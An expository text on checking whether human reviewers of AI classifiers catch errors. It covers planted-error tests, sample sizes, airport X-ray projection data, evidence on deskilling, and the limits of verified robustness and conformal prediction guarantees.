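However the review screen is designed, someone has to check that reviewers still catch errors once the system is in daily use. The override rate, the share of predictions that reviewers change, is a poor guide to the catch rate, though it is the easiest figure to get because the software logs every change. The table shows two invented departments. In each, the classifier gets 400 of 10,000 cases wrong.

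| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed | 300 (3%) | 300 (3%) |
| Errors caught | 260 | 100 |
| Correct predictions overturned | 40 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 65% | 25% |
| Cases wrong after review | 180 | 500 |

The two logs would look identical, yet review removes more than half of the errors in department A and adds 100 in department B. Changes in the override rate over time are just as hard to interpret, because a fall may mean that the classifier has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking its predictions.

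### Recording enough to calculate a catch rate

A hospital needs four facts about each case to tell the two departments apart: the reviewer's first judgment, the classifier's prediction, the final decision, and the correct answer, confirmed by later tests or follow-up. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend recording the clinician's decision before and after they see the AI's result, and counting changes from right to wrong as well as corrections.

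With two classes, a wrong prediction can have four outcomes:

| First judgment | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The reviewer kept the right answer and caught the error |
| Right | Wrong | The reviewer gave up the right answer for the classifier's |
| Wrong | Wrong | The reviewer and the classifier made the same mistake |
| Wrong | Right | The reviewer had second thoughts, although the classifier agreed with them |

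An ordinary log records only that the reviewer accepted a wrong prediction, not whether they had first judged the case correctly. The remedy depends on which happened. Hiding the prediction for longer might help reviewers who would otherwise change a correct answer, but it does not prevent mistakes they would have made on their own.

The truth is the hardest of the four to obtain. Li and Wang point out that surgery settles the diagnosis only for thyroid nodules that someone had a reason to remove, so accuracy among surgical patients is a poor estimate of accuracy among all patients.

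Random sampling avoids this problem. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) estimates a language model's accuracy by grouping its answers by stated confidence, checking a random sample from each group, and weighting each group's accuracy by its share of all answers. The estimate is valid even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because the method uses them only to group the answers. In simulations with 200 checks, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got proportionally more checks, and 4.6 when every group got the same number.

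A hospital can estimate a catch rate in the same way by sorting cases into changed and accepted predictions. Suppose department A follows up all 300 changes and finds that 260 were right. It then determines the correct classification for a random 500 of the 9,700 accepted predictions and finds seven errors, which suggests about 136 errors among all 9,700. The estimated catch rate is 260 / (260 + 136), or 66%.

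Seven errors in 500 cases are compatible with about 55 to 277 errors among all the accepted predictions, so the catch rate could be between 48% and 83%. That range is wide for 500 follow-ups, each of which might require another scan or months of waiting. Planting errors takes less time and effort because the tester already knows the correct answers.

### How to plant errors

A planted error is a known wrong prediction, or a known target, that a tester puts into a reviewer's normal work. A test has five steps:

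1. Choose the types of error that matter most, including both missed cases and false alarms. The classifier's own past mistakes are the best source. An expert should confirm that a careful reviewer could spot each one from the information on the screen.
2. Insert the cases unannounced and spread them across shifts. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but nothing on the screen should mark a test case.
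3. Make sure no patient can come to harm. Putting a false "no bleed" label on a current patient's scan is dangerous if the test system fails. It is safer to use a copy of an old scan under a test identity and have the software block any resulting report or treatment order.
4. Include old cases with correct predictions, and score wrong overrides as well as catches.
5. Repeat the test with new cases at regular intervals, and whenever the classifier or the screen changes.

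In *EduPanel*, a study outside safety work, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in a language model's ratings of teaching videos to test how well experts check them. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos on ten qualities. They then saw the model's scores, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own. The researchers had altered 34 of the model's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They later excluded eight of these because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error took outside knowledge.

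The experts disagreed with 44% of the remaining planted scores and with 10% of the model's correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A tester can therefore make reviewers look better or worse by choosing the size of the planted errors, which is another reason to use a classifier's real mistakes.

The experts changed their own ratings only 21% of the time when the model's score was a planted error and 17% of the time when it was correct. They had already scored the videos independently, so failing to object to a planted score usually did no harm. In most review stages, however, the prediction stands unless the reviewer changes it, so an error gets through even when the reviewer doubts it but doesn't act. A test should therefore score the final decision. The agreement ratings are still useful because a department could send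 predictions that reviewers doubt to a second reader.

### Projected threats in airport X-ray screening

Airports have tested screeners with planted threats during real work for more than 20 years. In threat image projection, an X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added an image. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

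In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projections seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' projection scores with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past them in bags. Screeners had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item in a covert test for each standard deviation increase in their projection score.

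The projections were too easy, however. Screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested two possible reasons with 83 screeners. Some projections look artificial, and in about one in six the threat lies at an odd angle to the objects around it. Without the misaligned images, the detection rate at the airport they studied would have fallen only slightly, from 88% to about 87%.

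The bigger problem was that the system often projected threats into bags or trays with little in them, while someone smuggling a bomb would probably choose a cluttered bag. When the researchers left out the images of nearly empty bags and trays, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower.

The airport data have other weaknesses. The hit rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. The two image libraries held about 1,000 images each, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. Screeners may also wrongly assume that a suspicious bag is safe when the system reports that it contains no projection.

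The data also lack a false-alarm rate, because the system recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, and many of those rejections were for liquids or electronics. A screener could therefore have improved their score by stopping more bags.

These screeners also worked without automated threat detection, so they had no prediction to follow. Their scores measure how well people find rare targets, not how well they resist a wrong prediction. To test the second skill, a hospital would have to plant an old scan that contains a bleed together with the prediction "no bleed".

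### How many planted errors a test needs

Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors. The best estimate of the catch rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 85%. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points on either side would take almost 300 planted errors.

A perfect score also leaves some doubt. If reviewers miss a share p of errors, the chance that they miss none of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is the solution of

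(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. So with no failures in 100 cases, the number of patients in the first stage of the Utah pilot, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The smallest test that can show with 95% confidence that reviewers catch at least 90% of errors has 29 planted errors, and reviewers must catch all of them. Many good reviewers would fail it. The table shows tests that meet the same confidence standard, and how often reviewers with a true catch rate of 95% would pass each one.

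| Planted errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a true catch rate of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% |
| 103 | 5 | 59% |
| 179 | 11 | 81% |

A hospital that wants a fair chance of confirming good performance therefore needs about 180 planted errors. A reviewer who gets one per working day would take more than eight months to see that many. A team of ten could finish in under four weeks if each person got different cases, but the result would be a team average, which could hide one reviewer who catches very few errors.

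Measuring how often reviewers overturn correct predictions takes even more test cases, because with an accurate classifier, overturning even 1% of them can cancel out the benefit of review. By the 3/n rule, reviewers would have to check about 300 correct predictions without overturning any to rule out a rate of 1%.

Gan and Gan's September 2026 paper, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, makes a similar point about d′. For people who detect half the errors and have a 5% false-alarm rate, a test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Adding 300 correct cases, but no more planted errors, reduces this to 0.16.

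Comparing individual reviewers fairly is also demanding. The airport study used reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not luck. If a test has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that a test k times as long will have a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the first half-year, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first indication. Reaching 0.9, which is preferable if a score can affect someone's job, would have taken 357. By the last half-year, those numbers had risen to 189 and 728, probably because so many screeners scored close to the maximum that it was hard to tell them apart. No screener saw as many as 728 projections in that half-year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

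### What planted errors miss

Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant. A library of the classifier's past mistakes is a good start, but it contains only mistakes that someone discovered. If the classifier and the reviewers both overlooked a rare kind of bleed and nobody followed up the patients, that kind of bleed will never enter the library, and the test will overstate the catch rate. Checking a random sample of accepted predictions can reveal some of these errors, so it is still worthwhile even though it gives an imprecise estimate of the catch rate.

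Planting errors also makes them more common, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. If a classifier makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases a week, adding 20 planted ones almost doubles the error rate reviewers face. Airports consider this a benefit, since they project fake threats into X-ray images partly to keep screeners alert. But if a hospital plants errors for a month and then stops, its catch rate will probably fall.

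Reviewers may recognise test cases taken from archived scans, which might come from a machine the hospital no longer uses or lack the patient's earlier images. If every old-looking scan has a wrong prediction, reviewers will learn to reject predictions on old-looking scans. Taking the correctly labelled test cases from the same archive removes that clue, although reviewers may still take more care when they suspect a test. Covert tests by outsiders are harder to recognise but more expensive, so airports run far fewer of them.

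### Whether working with AI erodes skill

A planted-error test with the classifier running does not measure how well reviewers can classify cases without it. They may need that skill during an outage, and they need it to notice that the classifier has started to fail.

The best-known evidence that this skill can decline comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres who looked for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off according to the date. In the three months before the tool arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least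 one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something other than lost skill may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the AI tool was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for other reasons.

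The results with the tool switched on are consistent with that explanation. Endoscopists using it found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, AI raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may overstate the benefit, because the endoscopists in those trials had grown used to AI and did worse than usual without it. We can't tell from their data which explanation is right. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, and these are the adenomas that matter most.

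A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among endoscopists after a period of working with AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI and 27.2% after it. The rate for the seven less experienced endoscopists rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase nearly disappeared when the analysis adjusted for which endoscopist performed each colonoscopy.

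The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced endoscopists, the Norwegian confidence interval still includes a fall of about five percentage points. Pedersen and colleagues also tested people after they had stopped using the AI, while the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. Any loss may therefore fade once people are used to working alone again. Even a temporary loss would matter to a hospital whose classifier fails for an afternoon, because its reviewers, like the Polish endoscopists, would be working only briefly without AI.

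### A model in which better automation leaves people less prepared

Gan and Gan show how an organisation could let skill decline without anyone being careless. In their economic model, people look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. Their skill fades without practice or training, and the organisation chooses how much of each to provide by minimising the total cost of practice, training and undetected errors.

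Skilled people catch more errors even while the checker is working, but a better checker leaves fewer errors for them to find. Each hour of practice then prevents less harm, so the organisation pays for less practice. The table shows the results after the checker has worked for a long time without interruption.

| Automated checker | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
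|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation with parameters that Gan and Gan chose, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. The pattern also depends on the checker replacing human skill, but some tools make an expert's interpretation more valuable.

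Averaged over working periods and interruptions, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the least informative checker, so the model does not support buying a worse checker. The organisation with the best checker is weak mainly just after that checker fails. It could address this by setting a minimum level of reviewer skill, such as enough to detect half of all errors whenever the checker fails. In the simulation, that minimum adds about 15% to the organisation's costs with the best checker and nothing with the other two.

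Training that starts after a failure can't help with the cases people must decide before it takes effect. If skill falls by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, an organisation must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times, the minimum skill it needs to avoid falling below that minimum in the meantime. It can also tell people to be more suspicious during an outage. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases worst-case detection from 21.5% to 50.6%, but it also leads to many more needless investigations.

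To find out how much skill its reviewers have kept, an organisation can test them on new cases with and without the automated aid. If people make full use of the aid, and its evidence is independent of theirs, then in Gan and Gan's model

(d′ with the aid)² = (d′ without it)² + (d′ of the aid alone)²

For example, a person with a d′ of 1.65 and an aid with a d′ of 2.5 should reach about 3.0 together. If they fall well short, the person and the aid may be relying on the same evidence, or the person may be deferring to the aid when it is wrong. If the person's unaided d′ falls from one test to the next, they are probably losing skill, even if their results with the aid stay excellent.

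### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Some industries already require people to keep up skills that automation might erode. Gan and Gan describe US rules for nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an annual operating test and practise responding to abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

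Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters more than long experience. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent flying was a better predictor of how well pilots performed a manual approach than total flight experience. But rules about practice work only if someone tracks how much people practice. The US aviation regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often, and three years later a government audit found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

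Gan and Gan propose adapting the reactor rules for people who check automated work. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of unaided checking and take a regular unaided test, and anyone who fell below the minimum would work under supervision. The minimum would be based on how many errors reviewers need to detect rather than on hours. Asking reviewers for a first judgment on a random tenth of cases, suggested earlier as a way to measure automation bias, would also give them regular unaided practice.

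## Separating what is guaranteed from what is only measured

A test with planted errors measures how well particular reviewers did over a particular period. A formal guarantee is a different kind of evidence. It is a mathematical statement that bounds a system's errors or behaviour as long as certain assumptions hold, and it has four parts:

- the claim, such as "the label does not change" or "at most 5% of the answers are wrong"
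- the cases it covers, which might be one image, every image close to it, or all future patients on average
- the assumptions, such as that future patients resemble past ones
- the proof that the claim follows from the assumptions.

A correct proof is no help if one of its assumptions is false, or if it proves less than the people relying on it think. Both problems arise with every guarantee that developers can currently offer for classifiers.

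### Proving that a label does not change

Changes to an image that are too small to see can sometimes change a classifier's label. Verified robustness rules this out in the neighbourhood of a given image. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call a classifier f ε-robust at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

For images, ε is often the largest change allowed in any single pixel value. Testing altered images cannot establish that the prediction stays the same under every allowed change, because there are too many images to test. Exact verification calculates limits on what the network can output for all of them.

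A toy example has a single pixel with brightness x. The network computes two intermediate values and labels the scan "bleed" if the score is above zero:

h₁ = max(0, x − 0.4)

h₂ = max(0, 0.6 − x)

score = h₁ + h₂ − 0.05

The scan has x = 0.5, and we want to prove that the label is the same for every x from 0.4 to 0.6. In that range h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 0.2, so the score is at least 0 + 0 − 0.05 = −0.05. This bound is too low to settle the label, because it allows for h₁ and h₂ both being 0 at the same x, which never happens. We can get a higher bound by splitting the range in half. From 0.4 to 0.5, h₂ is at least 0.1, and from 0.5 to 0.6, h₁ is at least 0.1. The score is therefore at least 0.05 in each half, and the label is "bleed" throughout.

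Verification software tries to prove a claim about a network with thousands of intermediate values by splitting the problem into cases. It keeps splitting until it has proved the claim for every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. It can split the range of inputs, or treat separately the cases where a unit's output is zero and where it is positive. Each unit can double the number of cases, so the work can grow very quickly with the size of the network. The problem is NP-complete for common types of network, so no known method is fast on all of them.

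Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of an annual competition in exact verification in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

The participants vote on which problems to include, and many of the networks are small, so that 94% is not a success rate for classifiers in general. One set of problems used aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units and five inputs. The vision transformers (a common modern design for image classifiers) had fewer than 80,000 parameters and classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The largest network had 138 million parameters but was used in only 18 problems, some of which allowed a change to just one pixel.

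Developers can also train a network to make its labels easier to prove stable. The table shows three such networks from the competition report, each checked on 10,000 small photographs with a limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph.

| Photographs and allowed change in each pixel value | Label right | Label right and proved stable | Undecided at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
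| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A change of 2/255 is two steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so this stability comes with a large loss of accuracy.

The third column combines a proof with a measurement. The software proves that each label is stable. To measure whether the labels are right, the researchers compare them with the known answers for their test photographs, which they could not do for a new patient because nobody has the answer.

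### Methods for larger networks

Randomized smoothing works on networks of any size. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the classifier label each copy, and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of noisy copies get the winning label, the vote cannot change within a distance of

R = σ × z(p)

where z is the same function as in the formula for d′, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58.

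The guarantee applies to the vote, not the original classifier. It has a small chance of being wrong because p must be estimated from a sample. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter calculate that certifying a distance of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes on the order of 100,000 noisy copies of one image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that makes certification almost ten times faster.

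Another approach is to build a network whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate as the image changes. The gap between the two highest scores then gives, with almost no extra computation, a distance within which the prediction cannot change. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales this approach to models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. One of the distances it reports is 1. Spread evenly over an image with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of that size alters each value by less than one brightness step.

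All these distances are tiny compared with the differences that hospital staff worry about, such as those caused by a new scanner, a patient who moved or a metal implant. Researchers have only recently begun to explore certified robustness in medical imaging, according to *CalCErt* (2026).

### A wrong label can be certified

No current method can certify that a prediction is correct. The proof in the toy example doesn't use the patient's diagnosis, so it is still valid if the patient has no bleed and the network is wrong for every x from 0.4 to 0.6. As Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate for a confidently wrong prediction only guarantees that the network stays confidently wrong on nearby inputs.

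*RAT* (2025) found that images a network had misclassified were generally closer to a change of label than those it had classified correctly. This distance could therefore help a deferral rule choose cases for review. But some misclassified images will still be far from a change of label, and a reviewer who sees "certified" on the screen could easily take it to mean "correct", so it would be safer not to show reviewers the certification.

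The software that issues certificates can also have bugs. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that an earlier program certified any case where all classes had equal scores, although the slightest change could change the label. In another demonstration, a program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as stable, although attacks within the certified distance succeeded.

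Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as missing its counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, another leading tool gave 94, and the runner-up gave none. The runner-up's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Rounding can also invalidate a guarantee. A proof treats numbers as exact, but a program rounds them, so the safe distance it computes can be too large (*Getting a-Round Guarantees*, 2022).

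### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, the source of the prediction sets described earlier, makes a claim about the truth instead of about stability. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside n cases with known answers that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. A high score means that the classifier considered the truth unlikely.
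3. Choose an error allowance α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new case, include every class whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

With 999 calibration cases and an allowance of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score, since 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. If that score is 0.83, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.17. A scan with a 30% probability of a bleed gets both labels, and one with a 10% probability gets only "no bleed".

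Suppose we add the new case's unknown score to the other 999. If the new case is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set includes the true class whenever that rank is 950 or lower, which has a probability of 95%, or possibly more if scores tie. This proof doesn't assume the classifier is good, because a poor classifier just produces larger sets.

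In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) write the third step differently, by adding an infinite score to the list. With too few cases, that score can become the threshold. For example, with ten calibration cases and an allowance of 5%, the threshold is the 11th smallest score, which is the infinite one. Every set then includes every class, so the guarantee holds but is useless.

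### What the 95% leaves out

The phrase "just another case of the same kind" stands for an assumption called exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable if they were equally likely to arrive in any order, so the new case is statistically no different from the calibration cases. Independent random draws from one population meet this condition. A hospital violates it if it calibrates on last year's patients and then buys a new scanner. It also violates it if it calibrates only on patients who had surgery, which it might do because those are the diagnoses it knows for certain.

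Even when the assumption holds, 95% is an average over all patients, and the guarantee sets no minimum for any particular group. If 90% of scans are ordinary and their sets include the correct label 98% of the time, the sets for the remaining 10% could include it only 68% of the time, and the average would still be 95% (0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68%). That 10% might be patients with implants or patients from one ethnic group.

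Rare classes are the worst example for safety. If only 1% of scans show a bleed, the sets could leave out "bleed" for every patient who has one and still include the true class for 95% of patients overall. A designer can prevent this by calibrating separately on scans with bleeds, which gives a 95% guarantee for those patients. The same method works for any group that the system can identify in advance and that has enough calibration cases, but not for each individual patient.

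The 95% is also an average over the sets of calibration cases the hospital might have collected. For a given set of 999 cases, the true figure will usually lie between about 93.6% and 96.3%.

Conformal risk control extends the method to other kinds of harm. Instead of counting only whether the set includes the truth, it limits the average of any loss that cannot increase as the output gets more cautious. One example is the share of a tumour that a program fails to outline. If the loss is always between 0 and 1, the designer chooses a setting for which

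(n × average loss on the calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 cases and a limit of 5%, the average loss on the calibration cases must be at most about 4.9%. The guarantee depends on exchangeability. Like the 95% figure, it applies to an average, so a program could meet the limit by outlining most tumours almost perfectly while missing a few completely.

When conformal prediction decides which cases go to a person, the cases nobody reviews can have a higher error rate than the prediction sets have overall. In Bary and colleagues' method, the classifier's label stands if the set contains only one class. Suppose 600 of 1,000 scans get a single label, the other 400 get both labels, and the sets include the correct label 95% of the time. A set with both labels always includes the correct one, so all 50 errors are among the 600 unreviewed scans, which gives those scans an error rate of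 8.3% rather than 5%.

### Bounding the errors on accepted cases

A developer can put an upper bound on the error rate for cases the classifier decides alone by fixing the confidence threshold in advance, running the classifier on a fresh random sample with known answers, and counting the errors among predictions above the threshold. If there are no errors in 3,000 such predictions, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the error rate. One error would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

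The threshold must be fixed in advance because people could otherwise pick one that did well by luck. A rule with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of making no errors on 3,000 accepted cases. If a team tried 20 such rules on separate samples, it would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one perfect result. To avoid this, the team can choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another, or it can test all 20 on the same cases and hold each to a stricter standard by dividing the 5% by 20. A perfect score on 3,000 cases then gives an upper bound of about 0.2% on the error rate.

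The 0.1% bound covers all errors together, so the rate of missed cases could still be high. If only 30 of the 3,000 accepted scans showed a bleed and the classifier got all 30 right, the upper bound on its miss rate among accepted bleeds would be almost 10%.

The bound also stops where the classifier stops deciding. It comes from cases that the classifier kept, so it contains no information about what happens to the rest. The error rate on those depends on how well a person judges hard cases. If the classifier keeps 70% of cases with an error rate of 0.1%, and people get 6% of the other 30% wrong, the overall error rate is

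0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 6% = 1.87%

More than 95% of the errors are in the cases sent to human reviewers, which the bound does not cover. Raising the threshold might further improve the bound on accepted cases while sending more cases to reviewers whose accuracy nobody has tested.

Gulati and Wunder describe their scoring method as a tool for auditing a system, not a guarantee of correctness, and they say that users must validate it again after any change to the model, the data or the way the model runs. Their identity for the error rate among unreviewed cases is exact for the test cases, but applying it to future cases requires assuming that those cases are similar.

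### Guarantees compared with human review

| | Verified robustness | Conformal prediction | Error bound on accepted cases | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | No change within a stated distance alters the label | The set includes the true class at least 95% of the time on average | At most 0.1% of accepted cases are wrong | Reviewers catch a certain share of errors, such as 39% of missed cancers |
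| Assumptions | The proof describes the network as it actually runs, and the software has no bugs | New cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases | The threshold was fixed in advance, and the test cases are a random sample of future ones | The errors, reviewers and working conditions are like those in the test |
| Evidence | A proof about the network | A proof, plus calibration cases with known answers | A probability calculation, plus test cases with known answers | Experiments, planted errors and follow-up of patients |
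| Behaviour under distribution shift | Still true, but the label may be wrong more often | Can fail without warning | Can fail without warning | Unpredictable, because people may adapt, or may not notice |
| Who notices when it fails | Someone who finds a counterexample | Someone who checks later cases against the truth | Someone who checks later cases against the truth | Sometimes the reviewer, otherwise someone who checks later cases |

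The best argument for keeping human reviewers is that they can notice errors nobody anticipated, whereas a proof covers only what someone wrote into it. If a technician files a scan under the wrong name, the image itself is ordinary. The label may be stable and the prediction set may include the right class for that image, but the wrong patient gets the treatment. A radiologist who knows that the patient had a kidney removed can see that the scan shows two kidneys.

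People notice unexpected problems erratically, which is the argument against relying on reviewers to catch them. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not report noticing the AI's decline, even after ten wrong recommendations in a row. A small change in how a scanner processes images would be harder to spot. Nobody has a list of the surprises that reviewers will catch, so nobody can calculate how much safety they add. The claim that a doctor would notice needs testing, and a test can include only the surprises that the tester thought of.

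Software can check some assumptions more reliably than people can. It can compare the scanner model, the patient's age and the range of scores with those in the calibration data, and send anything unusual to a person. Reviewers could then have a short list of the assumptions that software cannot check, and the authority to stop the system if one fails. This makes good use of their knowledge of the wider situation, but a safety calculation should not assume that they will catch any of these failures.

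### Guarantees built around a person's input

Some researchers have tried to bring the person inside the guarantee. In the 2025 framework by Noorani and colleagues, a person first proposes a set of plausible answers, and an AI then removes some and adds others. The method controls two rates:

- If the person's set includes the truth, the AI removes it at most a share ε of the time.
- If the person's set leaves out the truth, the AI adds it at least a share 1 − δ of the time.

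This requires one conformal threshold for answers the person proposed and another for answers they did not. Each threshold comes from its own calibration cases, divided by whether the person's set included the correct answer.

In one experiment, the researchers used people's labels for blurry and noisy photographs with 16 possible classes. At the highest level of noise, sets of the two most popular labels included the correct label 80% of the time. When combining these sets with an AI's predictions, the researchers aimed to keep the correct label in 95% of the cases where people had included it and to add it in 70% of the cases where they had not. This should give 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%, and the combined sets did include the correct label 90% of the time. They averaged 1.49 labels, compared with 2 in the people's sets. The AI alone needed 1.65 labels to do as well as the combined sets.

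The guarantee assumes that both the cases and the sets of answers people propose are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, so people have to keep proposing answers as they did during calibration. Noorani and colleagues admit that this assumption is fragile, because people who work with an AI learn what it is good at and change what they propose. A radiologist who discovers that the AI usually adds missing diagnoses may start to propose fewer.

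Their experiments also used few real experts. The sets for the photographs combined labels from several members of the public. The medical test used invented patients and took the "human" diagnoses from a rule-based program. A third test created the human input by adding noise to the true answers.

They offer a second version that makes no assumption about people or cases, but needs to learn the truth after every case. It adjusts each threshold as it goes along:

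new threshold = old threshold + η × (1 if the set wrongly left out the truth, otherwise 0, minus the target error rate)

With a target error rate of 5% and a step size η of 0.01, the threshold rises by 0.0095 after an error and falls by 0.0005 after a success. The rises and falls balance when one case in 20 is an error, whatever causes the errors.

This guarantee is weak over short periods. With these settings, the proof ensures only that the error rate is within about 10 percentage points of the target after 1,000 relevant cases, and within one point after 10,000. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the sets change more from case to case.

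The follow-up, *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), extends the second version to conversations in which the person and the AI respond to each other several times. Users can define what counts as harm. For example, they can count it as harm whenever the AI leaves out a correct answer the person has proposed, or only when the person has proposed that answer twice. The proof again assumes nothing about the person, but it requires the correct answer to become known after each problem.

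The researchers tested the method on 50 people, who each did 20 trials. Participants saw a cluttered image for one second and guessed how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, giving a range of three numbers. They then saw the AI's set of possible answers, looked again and revised their guess. The error rates of the AI's sets settled near their targets, as expected from the proof.

The participants' own answers were not guaranteed, only measured. In one version of the system, people whose first guess included the right answer abandoned it in 5.1% of trials when the AI's sets also included it, and in 35.3% when the AI left it out. In another version, people whose first guess was wrong found the right answer in 35.8% of trials when the AI supplied it, and in 6.4% when it did not. Better sets led to better answers, but people who started with a wrong guess still missed the right answer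 in almost two thirds of the trials in which the AI supplied it.

The guarantee limits errors in the AI's sets, not in the person's final decision, because the method assumes nothing about the person. The method also needs the true answer after each case, which is a serious obstacle in medicine. In breast screening, the thresholds could be adjusting three years late, too late to protect patients. The method is better suited to work where the answer arrives quickly, such as forecasting next-day demand for hospital beds.

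### Bounding the whole system

A hospital can still bound the error rate of its final decisions by treating the classifier, the deferral rule, the screen and the reviewers as a single procedure. It runs ordinary cases with known or later confirmed answers through the whole procedure and counts the wrong final decisions. It doesn't need to know the catch rate, the wrong override rate or how often reviewers and the model make the same errors, because the final decisions already reflect all three.

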